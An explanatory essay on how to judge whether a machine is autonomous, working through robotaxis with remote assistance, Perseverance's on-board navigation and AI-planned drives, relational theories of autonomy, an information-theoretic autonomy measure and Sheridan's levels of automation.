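# Judging whether a machine is autonomous: which system, independent of whom, and in what

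## What people mean when they call a machine autonomous

In the loosest everyday sense, an autonomous machine is one that works without a person operating it. Engineers, lawyers, soldiers and philosophers apply the word to planetary rovers, driverless taxis, weapons and software that writes other software, but they mean different things by it. The term was used in politics long before it was used in engineering. The field has no single technical definition, so two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is autonomous.

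In a hypothetical taxi ride, a passenger in San Francisco orders a car from Waymo, the American robotaxi company, and rides off with nobody at the wheel. At a construction site where the cones stand in an odd pattern, the car's software sends a question to an employee at a remote centre about which lane the cones close. The employee looks at the camera feeds and answers, and the car drives on to the address the passenger typed in. The question about the cones is the company's own example, from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024).

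Waymo calls such rides autonomous. Its software controls the car throughout, and Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the remote staff's messages as advice that the system can use or reject. In a filing with the California regulator about a power cut in December 2025, Waymo wrote of "fully autonomous" paid trips and, a few lines later, of cars that request confirmation from remote staff that they may cross a junction with dead traffic lights. The company evidently sees no conflict between the two, and there would be none under the United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Under the Act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment, and no individual, controls its motion, and if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. The Act does not apply in San Francisco, and this part of it was not yet in force when it became law, but its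 definition fits the ride well enough.

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering standard that defines terms for driving automation, gives two reasons against using the word "autonomous". It holds that a system which depends on communication or cooperation with outside entities is "cooperative rather than autonomous", and that no driving system governs itself, since all of them run on algorithms and obey users' commands. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, finds that the industry's use of remote staff raises questions about the "true level of autonomy" that companies have achieved.

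None of these speakers is wrong about the ride. The British definition concerns who moves the car and who stands ready to take over. SAE International's objections concern what the car needs from outside and who sets the rules it runs on. No single quantity measures how autonomous the whole ride is, so Markey's phrase, which suggests that the companies are hiding one, is the least helpful. There is a figure for how often staff step in, and Markey (2026) complained to the federal road-safety regulator that the companies refused to disclose it.

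### Four senses of the word

The oldest sense of autonomy is self-rule, which Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, traces to the self-determination of city-states in Greek political philosophy. People now also call individuals and groups autonomous when they make informed, uncoerced decisions. A hospital patient who refuses an operation exercises autonomy in this sense, even if she depends heavily on the nurses. Kant used the term more strictly, to mean that a rational being gives the moral law to itself.

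Engineers usually mean that a machine runs without human intervention. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues that grew out of a Stanford course, defines robot autonomy as the capacity to perceive an environment and act in pursuit of objectives "without direct external guidance, particularly from human operators". This definition doesn't require the robot to set its own objectives, so a delivery robot travelling to an address chosen by a customer qualifies.

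A third sense is the ability to look after oneself. French speakers call a person who can live independently *autonome*, and a machine comes close to this if it can recharge itself, recover from faults and get itself unstuck.

In the most demanding sense, a machine is autonomous only if it has goals of its own. Some computer scientists, including Michael Luck and his colleagues in 2002, have argued that autonomy should be defined as generating one's own goals. Many philosophers would agree. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (Spiegel, 2024) reports that they won't even credit an artificial system with "agency" until it can deliberate about and evaluate goals that it has set for itself. The taxi did not meet that standard, because its goal came from the passenger.

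Much of the disagreement over whether machines are autonomous arises because people switch between these senses. For example, a company shows that its product runs without intervention, and the public takes this to mean that the product has a will. Or a critic points out that a machine has no will and thinks this refutes a claim about how many staff it needs.

### Self-directedness and self-sufficiency

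For practical purposes, the most useful distinction is between self-directedness and self-sufficiency, as Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues call them in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as in an "autonomous region". Self-sufficiency is an entity's ability to take care of itself. For a machine, that means doing a task and continuing to operate without outside help.

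Self-sufficiency and self-direction can each exist without the other. A learner driver in her last lesson before the test may be able to drive across town unaided while her instructor still chooses every turn, so she is self-sufficient at driving but not self-directed. A robot vacuum cleaner that keeps getting caught on cables is self-directed but not self-sufficient, because nobody steers it or tells it which room to clean next, but somebody has to free it.

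According to SAE International, robotics researchers long used "autonomous" for systems with the "ability and authority" to make decisions independently. This older engineering usage combined ability, which engineers build and test, with authority, which people grant and can withdraw without changing the machine.

Bradshaw and colleagues chart the two qualities on two axes and name a problem for each corner. A machine low in both is a burden to its operators, while one high in both may still be hard for the people around it to understand or predict. The other two corners represent the errors that matter most when someone decides how much freedom to give a machine.

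Under-reliance is giving a machine less freedom to act on its own than it could handle. One example is NASA's early Mars rovers, whose autonomous capabilities the agency did not fully trust. Failure would have been very expensive, so a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged the rovers instead. This may not have been a mistake, although the term "under-reliance" implies that it was. Calling it under-reliance requires knowing that the rover would have coped on its own, which is hard for a cautious operator with a single rover on another planet to find out.

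The opposite error is over-trust, which means letting a machine operate in a situation beyond its capabilities. One example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, described in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* (Chesterman, 2019). An Uber test car hit her at 40 miles an hour as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on a March night in 2018. The software had detected her, classifying her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. Uber had put a safety driver behind the wheel to step in when necessary, but the system had no means of alerting the driver, and the police concluded that she had most likely been watching a television show on a streaming service for the previous twenty minutes. The car was therefore running without the constant supervision it was supposed to have.

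The case also shows why the two qualities need judging function by function. The system determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car should brake hard, but Uber had switched off emergency braking to reduce the risk of erratic behaviour. So the car had too much freedom in driving along an unlit road and perhaps too little in stopping, though the braking may have been as unreliable as Uber feared.

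The British definition gives an odd result when applied to the crash. While the safety driver watched the road, an individual was monitoring the car with a view to intervening, so the car was not travelling "autonomously". On a literal reading, it became autonomous once she looked away, even though it was no more competent than before. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* avoids this problem by making autonomy only half of its test. To count as self-driving, a vehicle must also be capable of travelling that way "safely and legally". In effect, the test requires both self-directedness and self-sufficiency.

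Both qualities are relative to a task and a setting. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that a thermostat has plenty of each when its task is to keep a house warm, but it would fail outdoors in Antarctica. They add that "autonomous system" is strictly a misnomer, since no machine or person performs competently in every task and situation. That is true, but it is a reason to state the task and setting in which a machine is autonomous, and hardly a reason to give up the word.

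They are less convincing when they treat the view of Luck's group, that autonomy means generating one's own goals, as a belief in autonomy as self-sufficiency. A machine could generate goals without being able to reach any of them, and a very capable machine might never generate its own. Whether a machine has its own goals is better judged separately, on separate evidence.

### Automatic or autonomous

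Most people feel a difference between an automatic machine and an autonomous one. A washing machine is automatic, while a robot that finds its way through an unfamiliar building seems to be something more. People who have tried to define the boundary put it in different places.

Chesterman distinguishes automated from autonomous machines by human supervision. Cruise control is automated because it regulates the speed while the driver remains in active control. A vehicle is autonomous if it can make decisions without input from a driver, and it may not have one. Gammelli and colleagues focus on how much the designers worked out beforehand. They treat autonomy as a subset of automation that emphasises active decision-making. A welding robot may constantly use feedback to adjust its movements, but it is still ordinary automation because engineers have arranged the factory around it and anticipated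 the variations it will meet. An autonomous robot must work under weaker assumptions about its surroundings and find new courses of action when those surroundings change.

These two tests give different results for a driverless airport shuttle. Such shuttles have run for decades on enclosed tracks, with barriers to keep everything else out. Nobody aboard is supervising, so the shuttle has a fair claim to be autonomous on the first test. On the second it is only automated, because its designers have removed nearly every surprise.

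Rehak would call these machines automated rather than autonomous. In his account, the technical term originally meant only that a machine was more flexible than an assembly line in how it reached its goals, while people outside the machine still set those goals. He concludes that "autonomous driving" should be called "automated driving", and SAE International separately reached the same recommendation. Spiegel starts from the philosophers' complaint that engineers blur a real distinction between beings that set their own rules and automata that follow movements programmed from outside. She accepts that the terms have different connotations but regards the boundary as fluid, because learning algorithms operate quite independently of their programmers and users and are in that respect more autonomous than a coffee machine.

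So there is no agreed technical line, and probably no one needs one. A regulator or buyer wants to know whether the shuttle can operate without staff and in which surroundings, and both questions have answers whatever the shuttle is called.

### Operators, users and developers

The phrase "without human intervention" doesn't specify which humans. The operator is the person or team that runs a machine while it works. The user is the person it serves, and the developer is whoever made it. In the taxi ride, the passenger was the user, and Waymo was both developer and operator. The car steered and braked independently of its user but depended entirely on her for its destination. It was independent of its operator for most of the trip, but not at the cones.

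Other vocabularies classify people differently. SAE International uses "user" for almost everybody with a part in the trip, including passengers, remote drivers and the dispatchers of driverless cars. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds a role with no engineering counterpart, the "authorised self-driving entity", which it defines as a person designated under the authorisation requirements. The Act also counts software, and electronic equipment outside the vehicle that interacts with equipment inside it, as part of the vehicle's "equipment", so a computer in another city can legally be part of the car's equipment.

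The roles are easier to distinguish with an AI agent, an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code or sending messages. One company (the developer) trains the model, a second (the operator) runs it on its own servers, and an employee of a third (the user) asks it to fix a bug in a program. The agent may then work for hours without further input from the user, but within limits the operator set and in ways the developer's training shaped. Calling the agent "autonomous" therefore conveys very little unless the writer names the party it is independent of. The word "agent" does not help either, because in computer science, as Spiegel notes, it covers any program that executes the commands of programmers, users or other programs.

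### Who has to decide

Buyers have to judge a machine's autonomy because calling it autonomous usually implies that it will save labour. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that competing definitions of autonomy had confused developers, acquisition officers, operators and commanders, and had wasted time and money. Bradshaw and colleagues, who quote the report, warn that more autonomy requires different kinds of human expertise and does not always reduce the number of people needed.

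Regulators have to judge whether a machine is autonomous before it goes into use. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the assessment depends on where and in what circumstances the car is meant to travel, so the same car may pass in one town and fail in another.

Courts consider whether a machine is autonomous after something has gone wrong, often under laws that assume a human is in charge. Chesterman notes that the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic provides that every moving vehicle "shall have a driver". He argues that autonomy raises a different problem in each field. With cars the problem is managing risk, with weapons it is whether a machine should make certain decisions at all, and with public authorities that decide by algorithm it is legitimacy. A finding that is useful to a traffic court may therefore be no use to a tribunal on the laws of war.

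Philosophers want to know whether a machine could be responsible for what it does, or could have interests that count morally. In 2024, Spiegel saw no evidence that any AI was autonomous in the sense of being responsible, and thought it hard to predict whether one ever would be.

These people need different answers, but they can work through the same questions. The order matters because nobody can measure a machine's independence without first saying whom it is independent of, and judging responsibility without first looking at the staffing and the controls is guesswork.

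1. Which system is it, independent of whom or what, for which function, in what conditions and to what degree?
2. How much do the people who operate it still do while it works?
3. What else does it rely on to keep going, from remote staff and networks to power and suppliers?
4. Who can still approve, watch, stop, correct or withdraw it?
5. Whose goals and standards does it act on?
6. What follows for who is responsible, and for whether the machine itself has any moral standing?

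## Stating the claim in full: which system, independent of whom, for what

The claim "The robotaxi is autonomous" is incomplete because it doesn't specify whom the car is independent of, or in what. One complete version is that the car chooses its lane independently of Waymo's remote staff, on ordinary city streets, for nearly all of the trip. An inspector could check that against the company's records. A critic could accept it and still deny that the car chooses its destination independently of its passenger.

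A full autonomy claim states that system *x* is independent of party or thing *y*, for function *z*, in conditions *c*, to degree *d*. These five parts are a checklist, and not every claim has to state them all. Two engineers in the same workshop usually know which machine and which task they mean, but buyers, journalists or judges who read the short version fill the gaps differently.

### Where the form comes from

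The pattern comes from political philosophy. In 1958 Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative freedom, the absence of interference by other people, from positive freedom, roughly, being one's own master. MacCallum (1967), in *Negative and Positive Freedom*, replied that freedom is a single relation with three places, in which a person is always free *from* some obstacle *to* do or become something. Philosophers who seem to disagree about freedom mostly disagree about who counts as the person, what counts as an obstacle, and which actions are in question.

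One of his examples is the claim that a man called Smith is free to leave the country. The claim mentions only Smith and leaving, but its truth also depends on what counts as an obstacle, which the speaker hasn't said. Smith may face no legal bar and still be stuck because he has promised to stay, his job keeps him, or he can't afford the passage. Similarly, a manufacturer who calls a tractor autonomous because nobody sits in the cab hasn't said what the tractor is independent of. A farmer who has to walk out twice a day to clean its sensors would say it still depends on people.

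MacCallum also suggests why people leave the blank unfilled. People approve of the word "freedom", and partisans on every side have tried to win that approval for their own cause. The word "autonomous" has a similar appeal in sales brochures.

His idea of a single formula for freedom is among the most widely accepted claims in the field, according to Skinner's *A Third Concept of Liberty*. According to a teaching text from the Open University, Berlin objected that some important cases do not fit a formula with three places. His best-known example is a man struggling against his chains, who may want only to be rid of them and have no further plan. That may be a fair point about prisoners, but it has less force for machines, because a buyer can always ask what the machine is supposed to do independently. If there is no answer, the claim that it is autonomous can't be tested.

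MacCallum also gives the example of a chained man, who is locked up but unguarded. We can say he is unfree because of the chains or because he lacks a key. A warehouse robot that has stopped at a locked door is likewise both under somebody's control and without something it needs, so *y* must be able to stand for things as well as people.

Cristiano Castelfranchi, an Italian cognitive scientist, took the step from people to software agents. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), he calls autonomy a relational concept. He and his colleague Rino Falcone made the relation more exact in *Founding Autonomy* (2004), where they define an agent as autonomous from another agent, or from its environment, with respect to a particular resource that it needs for a particular goal. Otherwise it is dependent on them. A finding of autonomy therefore rules out only one specific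 dependence, and the agent may still have others.

The resource can be internal, such as a skill or knowledge, or external, such as access to a place or the help of others. Suppose a cleaning robot can clean any floor of an office block but needs the caretaker to call the lift. It is autonomous from the caretaker for cleaning the ground floor and dependent on him for cleaning the second. If the owner installs a radio link to the lift, the robot no longer needs the caretaker, but it now needs the lift's software. Engineers often make a machine independent of one thing by making it depend on another that costs less or fails less often.

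A dependence can exist without anyone noticing it. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a researcher's blog post on a book by Castelfranchi and Rosaria Conte, explains that some relations between agents are objective, meaning that an outside observer could describe them even if the agents are unaware of them. An operator may sincerely call a machine independent of a supplier and discover the dependence only when the supplier goes bankrupt.

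### Which system

How autonomous an AI coding agent is depends on what counts as part of the system. Its core is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model alone can't run the code it writes, so to fix a bug it needs a person to copy the code, run it and report the result at every step. If the same model is connected to a file system and a command line, the combined system can change the code, run the tests and try again by itself. The model hasn't changed, so the new independence should be attributed to the model with its tools rather than to the model alone.

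For a vehicle, the system can similarly be the driving software alone, the car with its sensors, the car with the distant computers that send it maps, or the car with its whole company. The British Act counts distant equipment as part of the system but not people, which is defensible in a law that has to determine whether a person is driving.

Even in a single product, it may be hard to tell where the system ends and the thing it is supposed to be independent of begins. Bryson, in a set of lecture slides called *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, describes an AI "friend" as a small store of memories about one user, on top of a model and safety training that two billion copies share. She calls this friend "by no means autonomous". If *x* is the friend and *y* is the company, she is surely right, because the friend would vanish if the company switched off its servers. If *y* is instead the company's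 employees and *z* is writing the next reply, she would be wrong, because no employee takes part in writing it.

There is a serious argument for counting people as part of the system. A trading program moves no money until brokers and clients connect to it and treat its output as orders. A drone strike counts as an act of war only because of the government and the chain of command behind it. People launch, watch and repair these machines, and a description that omits those people makes it seem that the machine came to behave as it does without them. On this view, the real AI system is the software together with the people and institutions that make it useful, a combination that scholars of technology call a sociotechnical system.

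The argument is right about where an investigator should look, but using it to fill in *x* has an awkward result. If a puppeteer counts as part of the system, then the system moves without anyone outside it pulling the strings. Similarly, a radio-controlled toy becomes independent of the child holding the controls as soon as the child counts as a component. Anyone can make any machine independent of any helper this way, without doing any engineering.

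Widening a system's boundary does not make it autonomous in every respect, because it still depends on things outside the boundary. A robotaxi system that includes all the company's employees still needs electricity, a mobile network and a permit. Its independence of those employees is trivial, because they are part of it, and its remaining dependences are those of any ordinary firm, so it is autonomous in the same sense as a bakery.

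Anyone counted as part of the system *x*, then, can't also be among the people *y* it is said to be independent of. A claimant can draw a narrow boundary that leaves these people out and admit that they help, or draw a wide one that includes them and give up the claim of independence from them. But the claimant may not change the boundary partway through, for example by measuring how safely cars travel with remote staff on call and then describing the car by itself as that safe. People who favour the wide boundary can avoid this by using two nouns, one for the artefact that runs without intervention and another for the artefact together with its people.

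MacCallum found the same stretching and shrinking in arguments over freedom. Some writers shrink the person to a rational self hidden inside the body, so her own passions become obstacles to her freedom. Others stretch the person to include her nation, so interference with the nation is interference with her. He thought both groups share the same concept of freedom but differ over what a person is, and that they should argue about that difference.

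The best boundary for the system depends on who is asking. Someone budgeting for staff needs a narrow boundary that excludes every paid helper, because otherwise the budget could leave out their wages. A pedestrian crossing the road needs a wide one, because the whole arrangement affects her and she has no reason to care which part of it detected her. The wide boundary often matters most for questions of responsibility.

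### Independent of whom, or of what

Several kinds of thing can fill the *y* place. The least familiar is the stimulus, meaning whatever has just happened to the machine. A motion-sensor light comes on whenever something moves, so its surroundings determine its behaviour. *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (Castelfranchi, 2011) contrasts this with a true agent, which compares what it meets with a goal. The agent acts only if the world doesn't already match the goal, so the same event can have different effects at different times. It also responds to things that are not there, above all the expected results of its own actions. A chess program that declines a free pawn because of what would follow five moves later has this kind of autonomy, though it cannot choose whether to play.

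Castelfranchi calls independence from other agents social autonomy. It may cover only the agent's choice of means or also its choice of goals, and autonomy over goals needs to be examined separately.

When a person delegates a task to a machine, the machine both depends on that person and is independent of them. A user might ask a software assistant to book the 9.40 train to Leeds, to get her to Leeds by noon, or to sort out the Leeds meeting. The first request leaves the assistant almost nothing to decide, while with the third it may decide that a telephone call would do instead. In all three cases it depends on her for the task, and the wording of her request determines how much of the rest it decides without her. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) proposes specifying levels of autonomy in this way, by levels of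 delegation. The paper deals with systems whose autonomy changes with the situation, so a single fixed label would soon be out of date.

Their fuller 2004 list adds autonomy from norms, discretion and autonomy from control. Looking for a machine that has everything on the list would be a mistake. Castelfranchi notes that every action relies on some outside process to succeed. Bryson makes the same point about countries, none of which is fully autonomous, because their neighbours affect what they pay and which resources they can get.

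Depending on others can also benefit an agent. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that belonging to a group limits an agent's autonomy but may also provide powers and resources that increase that autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of a US Navy SEAL, whom most people would call highly autonomous. He relies on his team for things no individual could do, and the team relies on the rest of the navy. Without the team, he would be independent of his colleagues but able to do much less.

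### For which function, in which conditions

Each function needs to be narrow enough that one answer covers all of it. "Driving" includes steering, choosing a lane, choosing a route and choosing a destination. A robotaxi depends on different people for each, and a single label for the whole vehicle hides these differences. In a passage that Bradshaw and colleagues quote, the Defense Science Board likewise says that a military mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and that at any moment each may have its own division of work between person and computer.

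The opposite error is to define the function *z* so narrowly that success is guaranteed. A kettle is independent of its owner for switching itself off. This is true, and useful to someone with a bad memory, but too minor to justify an investment. A sensible *z* is a task that somebody wanted done.

Conditions include the place, the weather and the traffic, as the thermostat in Antarctica showed. They also include the period of time. Every machine depends on its developers to build it, but many run independently of them. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers needs no help once started, yet its author settled every step in advance. A claim about run time does not cover design time, and a critic who objects that "humans programmed it" has often switched from one to the other without noticing.

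MacCallum describes how speakers can mislead by leaving out conditions that the listener cares about. A man may be legally free to raise a family even though his society's economic arrangements make it impossible. Calling him simply free to raise a family, because the law allows it, invites misunderstanding. The reverse case would be a drone that has the technical ability to deliver parcels at night but operates in a town that forbids night flights.

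### To what degree

Often "mostly" is precise enough for *d*, but researchers have tried to measure it more precisely. Sviatoslav Brainov and Henry Hexmoor, who study software agents, developed a relative measure. As Bradshaw and colleagues summarise it, an agent is more autonomous the more independent it is of its physical environment or its social group. Hexmoor elsewhere calls autonomy "a social notion", which *Autonomy Reconsidered*, a paper on teams of humans and robots, takes to mean that interactions with some other entity define it.

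A simple ratio, much cruder than a research measure, can show what it means for autonomy to be relative. Suppose a warehouse robot faces 100 decisions about its route in one shift. The dispatcher settles 20 of them, other robots settle 30 by standing in the way, and the robot's own software settles the other 50. The robot's score is 80 out of 100 relative to the dispatcher, 70 relative to the other robots, and 50 relative to both together. All three figures are correct, so the robot has no single autonomy score.

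Such a ratio gives every decision equal weight, even if the dispatcher's 20 include where the robot goes and the robot's 50 are about which side of a pallet to pass. It also leaves out the dispatcher's power to overrule the robot if the dispatcher never uses it. *Autonomy Reconsidered* cites a three-part definition (how long the robot goes between interactions, how obedient it is and how much it tells people), and a robot could easily do well on one part and badly on another.

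Another approach looks for statistical traces of independence in a record of behaviour. Bertschinger and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, begin by separating a system from its environment. They then ask how much the system's present state helps to predict its next state, for someone who already knows the history of the environment. If it helps a lot, the system is in some sense determining its own course. In symbols, with S for the state of the system and E for the state of the environment:

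A = I(Sₜ₊₁ ; Sₜ | Eₜ, Eₜ₋₁, …) = H(Sₜ₊₁ | Eₜ, Eₜ₋₁, …) − H(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Eₜ, Eₜ₋₁, …)

H measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The first H is the uncertainty about the next state for someone who knows only the environment. The second is the uncertainty left once they also know the present state. The difference, I, is called conditional mutual information.

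Imagine a toy rover that passes each rock on the left or on the right, and a controller who sends it random signals.

- An obedient rover receives "left" or "right" before every rock and complies. The signals alone predict everything, so both uncertainties are zero and A is 0 bits.
- A headstrong rover ignores the signals and alternates sides, having picked its first side by chance. Someone who knows only the signals faces a coin toss (1 bit), and someone who also knows the last side faces no uncertainty, so A is 1 bit.
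- A rover that tosses a coin at every rock also ignores the controller. But its last side doesn't help to predict its next one, so A is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

The third result is a strength, because counting interventions alone would not show that the coin-tossing rover doesn't control itself, even though nobody else controls it.

Suppose the controller now stays silent before a random half of the rocks. The rover obeys any signal it gets and otherwise alternates sides. For an observer who knows only what the controller sent before the current rock, the rocks with a signal contribute 0 bits and the rest contribute 1 bit each, so A is 0.5. If the observer also remembers what the controller sent before the previous rock, they can work out the rover's side in half of the silent cases, and A drops to 0.25. Each further step of memory halves A again. The rover behaves the same way throughout, but A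 depends on how far back the observer remembers the signals.

A small change in the signals causes a bigger problem for the measure. If the controller sends "same side" or "other side" instead of "left" or "right", and the rover always complies, someone who knows the signals but not the first side has only even odds of guessing the next side. Someone who also knows the last side can predict it with certainty. A is therefore 1 bit, the same as for the headstrong rover, although this rover does exactly as it is told. Bertschinger and colleagues anticipate this kind of problem. They report that the measure works well when the system can't influence its environment and the two don't interact "synergetically". A synergetic interaction is roughly one in which the system and environment together predict the outcome better than either does alone.

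If the system fully controls its environment, they recommend leaving the environment's history out of the formula. If the system and its environment influence each other, they find that it remains ambiguous which caused what. This mutual influence is present in most working robots, since the operator's next command depends on the pictures the robot sent back.

The number also has little to do with usefulness. A robot that used each rock's shape to steer perfectly around it would score zero if the rocks are part of the environment, because an observer could predict every turn from the rocks. The formula comes closest to measuring autonomy from stimuli, but a buyer usually wants to know about autonomy from staff. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, found no consensus on any rigorous, quantifiable definition, and also asks whether a system's internal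 structure should count. For most practical judgements, a figure with a unit, such as hours without instructions, is more useful than any of these measures.

### Whether autonomy has to be relative

Some computer scientists reject the *y* place. Luck, Mark d'Inverno and their colleagues defined autonomy as the generation of goals, which they offered as an absolute alternative to the relative definitions. The goals come from what they call motivations, and it makes no difference whether anyone else is present.

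If autonomy is independence of somebody, a rover becomes more autonomous when its antenna snaps off, which sounds absurd. And a woman who calls a plumber depends on him to mend the pipe, but no one would say that she has lost any autonomy. These examples suggest that the relative account describes an agent's circumstances rather than the agent.

The relational reply is that the absolute definition also has a *y*, because calling a goal a machine's "own" contrasts it with the goals of its user, operator or developer. A coding agent that invents twenty small goals in order to fix a bug its user reported is independent of her for those goals but dependent on her for the goal of fixing the bug. If a developer built in the drives from which a robot derives its goals, whether those goals are the robot's own depends on whether the developer is one of the people it must be independent of. Castelfranchi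 regards having one's own goals as the complete form of autonomy, and he still places it within a relational scheme.

MacCallum's discussion of calling people free without qualification supports the reply. Taken literally, the description would mean that nothing obstructs them in anything, which is true of nobody in any society. If the speaker doesn't mean it literally, they have decided, without saying so, that certain obstacles don't count, and the argument should be about that decision.

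The two camps overlap. Nowostawski and Purvis (2007) reviewed the existing formal definitions and doubted that absolute autonomy made sense. But Hexmoor, who co-authored the relative measure, had already published an absolute one. *A model of absolute autonomy and power* (Hexmoor, 2002) defines absolute autonomy as an agent's liberty over its own preferences.

It seems best to keep the relational form and treat goal generation as one case of it, in which the function is choosing goals. That gives the absolutists most of what they want, since whether a machine has goals at all may well depend on how it works inside and not on who else is present. The relational account should also accept that a rover with a broken antenna becomes independent of Earth's commands. This sounds absurd only to someone who assumes that autonomy is always an accomplishment, and the rover's performance without those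 commands would soon show otherwise.

### A rover on Mars

NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, is a common example of an autonomous machine. People usually explain its autonomy by its distance from Earth. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so a round trip takes about forty. With that delay, nobody on Earth can steer it around a rock as it drives.

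The delay forces the rover to act independently of Earth for minutes at a time, but its engineers have let it do so for much longer. A system called AutoNav finds a way past obstacles between the waypoints that Earth sends. Nash, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions*, report that the rover's longest drive without human review covered 699.9 metres over three Martian days, and that AutoNav has executed or evaluated 90% of the total distance travelled. That figure can include distance for which AutoNav only checked the route, which is a smaller job than choosing one.

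Until this year, the rover was limited by errors in its estimate of its own position. It makes this estimate from camera images as it drives, and on a long drive the error can reach 35 metres. It might then stop early to avoid a hazard that was really somewhere else, and wait a day or more while specialists on Earth matched its pictures to a map. *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the mission, describes software that does this matching on board. It takes about two minutes and is accurate to about 25 centimetres. The rover first used it in regular operations on 2 February 2026.

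JPL concludes that operators can now command drives of "potentially unlimited distances without calling home", but this is a forecast. Two weeks later, the three-day record still stood and the software had been in regular use only twice. The software locates the rover by comparing the rover's pictures with an orbital map that people on Earth prepared and uploaded. The rover no longer needs the mapping specialists' daily attention to find its position, but it still depends on their map.

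It has no independence in choosing its mission. Scientists decide what it should look for, and people set the destination of even its longest drive in advance.

The *y* in the story changed in December 2025. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports two drives, of 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, for which a generative AI model, Anthropic's Claude, chose the waypoints. Human planners had done that job for 28 years, usually placing the points no more than 100 metres apart. Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, identified boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous route.

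The model planned the route on Earth, and the rover received its waypoints by radio as it always had. Along the way, the rover still chose for itself among possible paths, as JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows for the second drive. The rover was therefore as dependent on Earth as before. The larger system, made up of the rover and the planning model, became more independent of the small group of people who plan routes.

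How far the AI worked independently of people is open to question. According to JPL, it created the route "without the input of human route planners". JPL also says that engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables before they sent anything. Anthropic adds that JPL's engineers had first given the model data and experience from years of driving, and that they then reviewed its plans and made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, the drivers had ground-level pictures that the model had not seen, which showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, and they divided the route more precisely there.

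So NASA's phrase may fit the first draft of the route, but it doesn't fit the route sent to Mars. Both accounts are publicity from partners in the project, but Anthropic had reason to play up its model's share of the work, so its mention of the corrections is easier to believe. Anthropic also reports the engineers' estimate that the method will halve planning time, which would still leave half the work to do.

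With the places filled in, the rover's autonomy looks like this:

| System | Independent of | Function | Conditions | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | Operators on Earth | Driving on without review | Route and map already on board | Up to three Martian days and 699.9 metres, as of February 2026 |
| Rover | Mapping specialists | Finding its position | Orbital map already on board | Two regular uses by mid-February 2026 |
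| Rover | Scientists and operators | Choosing destinations | Whole mission | None |
| Rover with planning model | Human route planners | Setting waypoints | Two drives in December 2025 | First draft only; people reviewed and adjusted it |

The last row would change if the planning moved to Mars. In JPL's account, Matt Wallace, who manages its exploration systems office, asks readers to imagine intelligent systems aboard rovers, helicopters and drones as well as on the ground. With a planner on board, the rover itself would depend less on Earth for setting waypoints, and engineers could no longer correct each draft before the rover drove.

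## Measuring independence from the people who operate it

How independent a machine is of its operators depends on how much they still do while it works. Researchers have tried to measure this by rating the machine on a scale, by reading its code and by recording how people use it. The user of an AI agent often does the operator's job too. A programmer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug usually also watches it and stops it, so studies of agents mostly count what users do.

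These methods can measure permitted independence, which is how far people let a machine act without them, or possible independence, which is how far it could act without them and still succeed. NASA may have permitted its early Mars rovers less independence than they could handle, while Uber permitted its test car in Tempe more than it could handle.

### Ten levels of automation

A level of automation is a rank that describes how a person and a machine divide a task. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed the best-known scale while reviewing how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Thomas Sheridan later restated it with two colleagues, and most people now cite a version close to the one in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*:

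1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
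9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

Suppose an engineer on a ship is using a robot arm to take a nut off a bolt on the seabed. At level 4, the computer recommends a grip and she works the arm herself. At level 5, she presses a button to accept the grip and the arm does the rest. At level 6, the arm starts after ten seconds unless she stops it. If she has stepped away, the arm stays still at level 5 but starts anyway at level 6, so the step from level 5 to level 6 is bigger than it looks on the list.

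The steps between levels also change different things. From level 2 to level 4, the computer takes over more of the choosing. Levels 5 and 6 concern the person's consent, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards. An arm at level 9 is no more independent in removing the nut than an arm at level 7, but it is harder to supervise.

A single level also hides which part of the job the machine does. Parasuraman and colleagues separated four functions and rated each from fully manual to fully automatic: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A hospital monitor that takes a patient's pulse and sounds an alarm when it looks abnormal rates high on the first two functions but low on the last two, because a nurse chooses the treatment and gives it. A single rating for the monitor would average these ratings and describe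 none of the four functions correctly.

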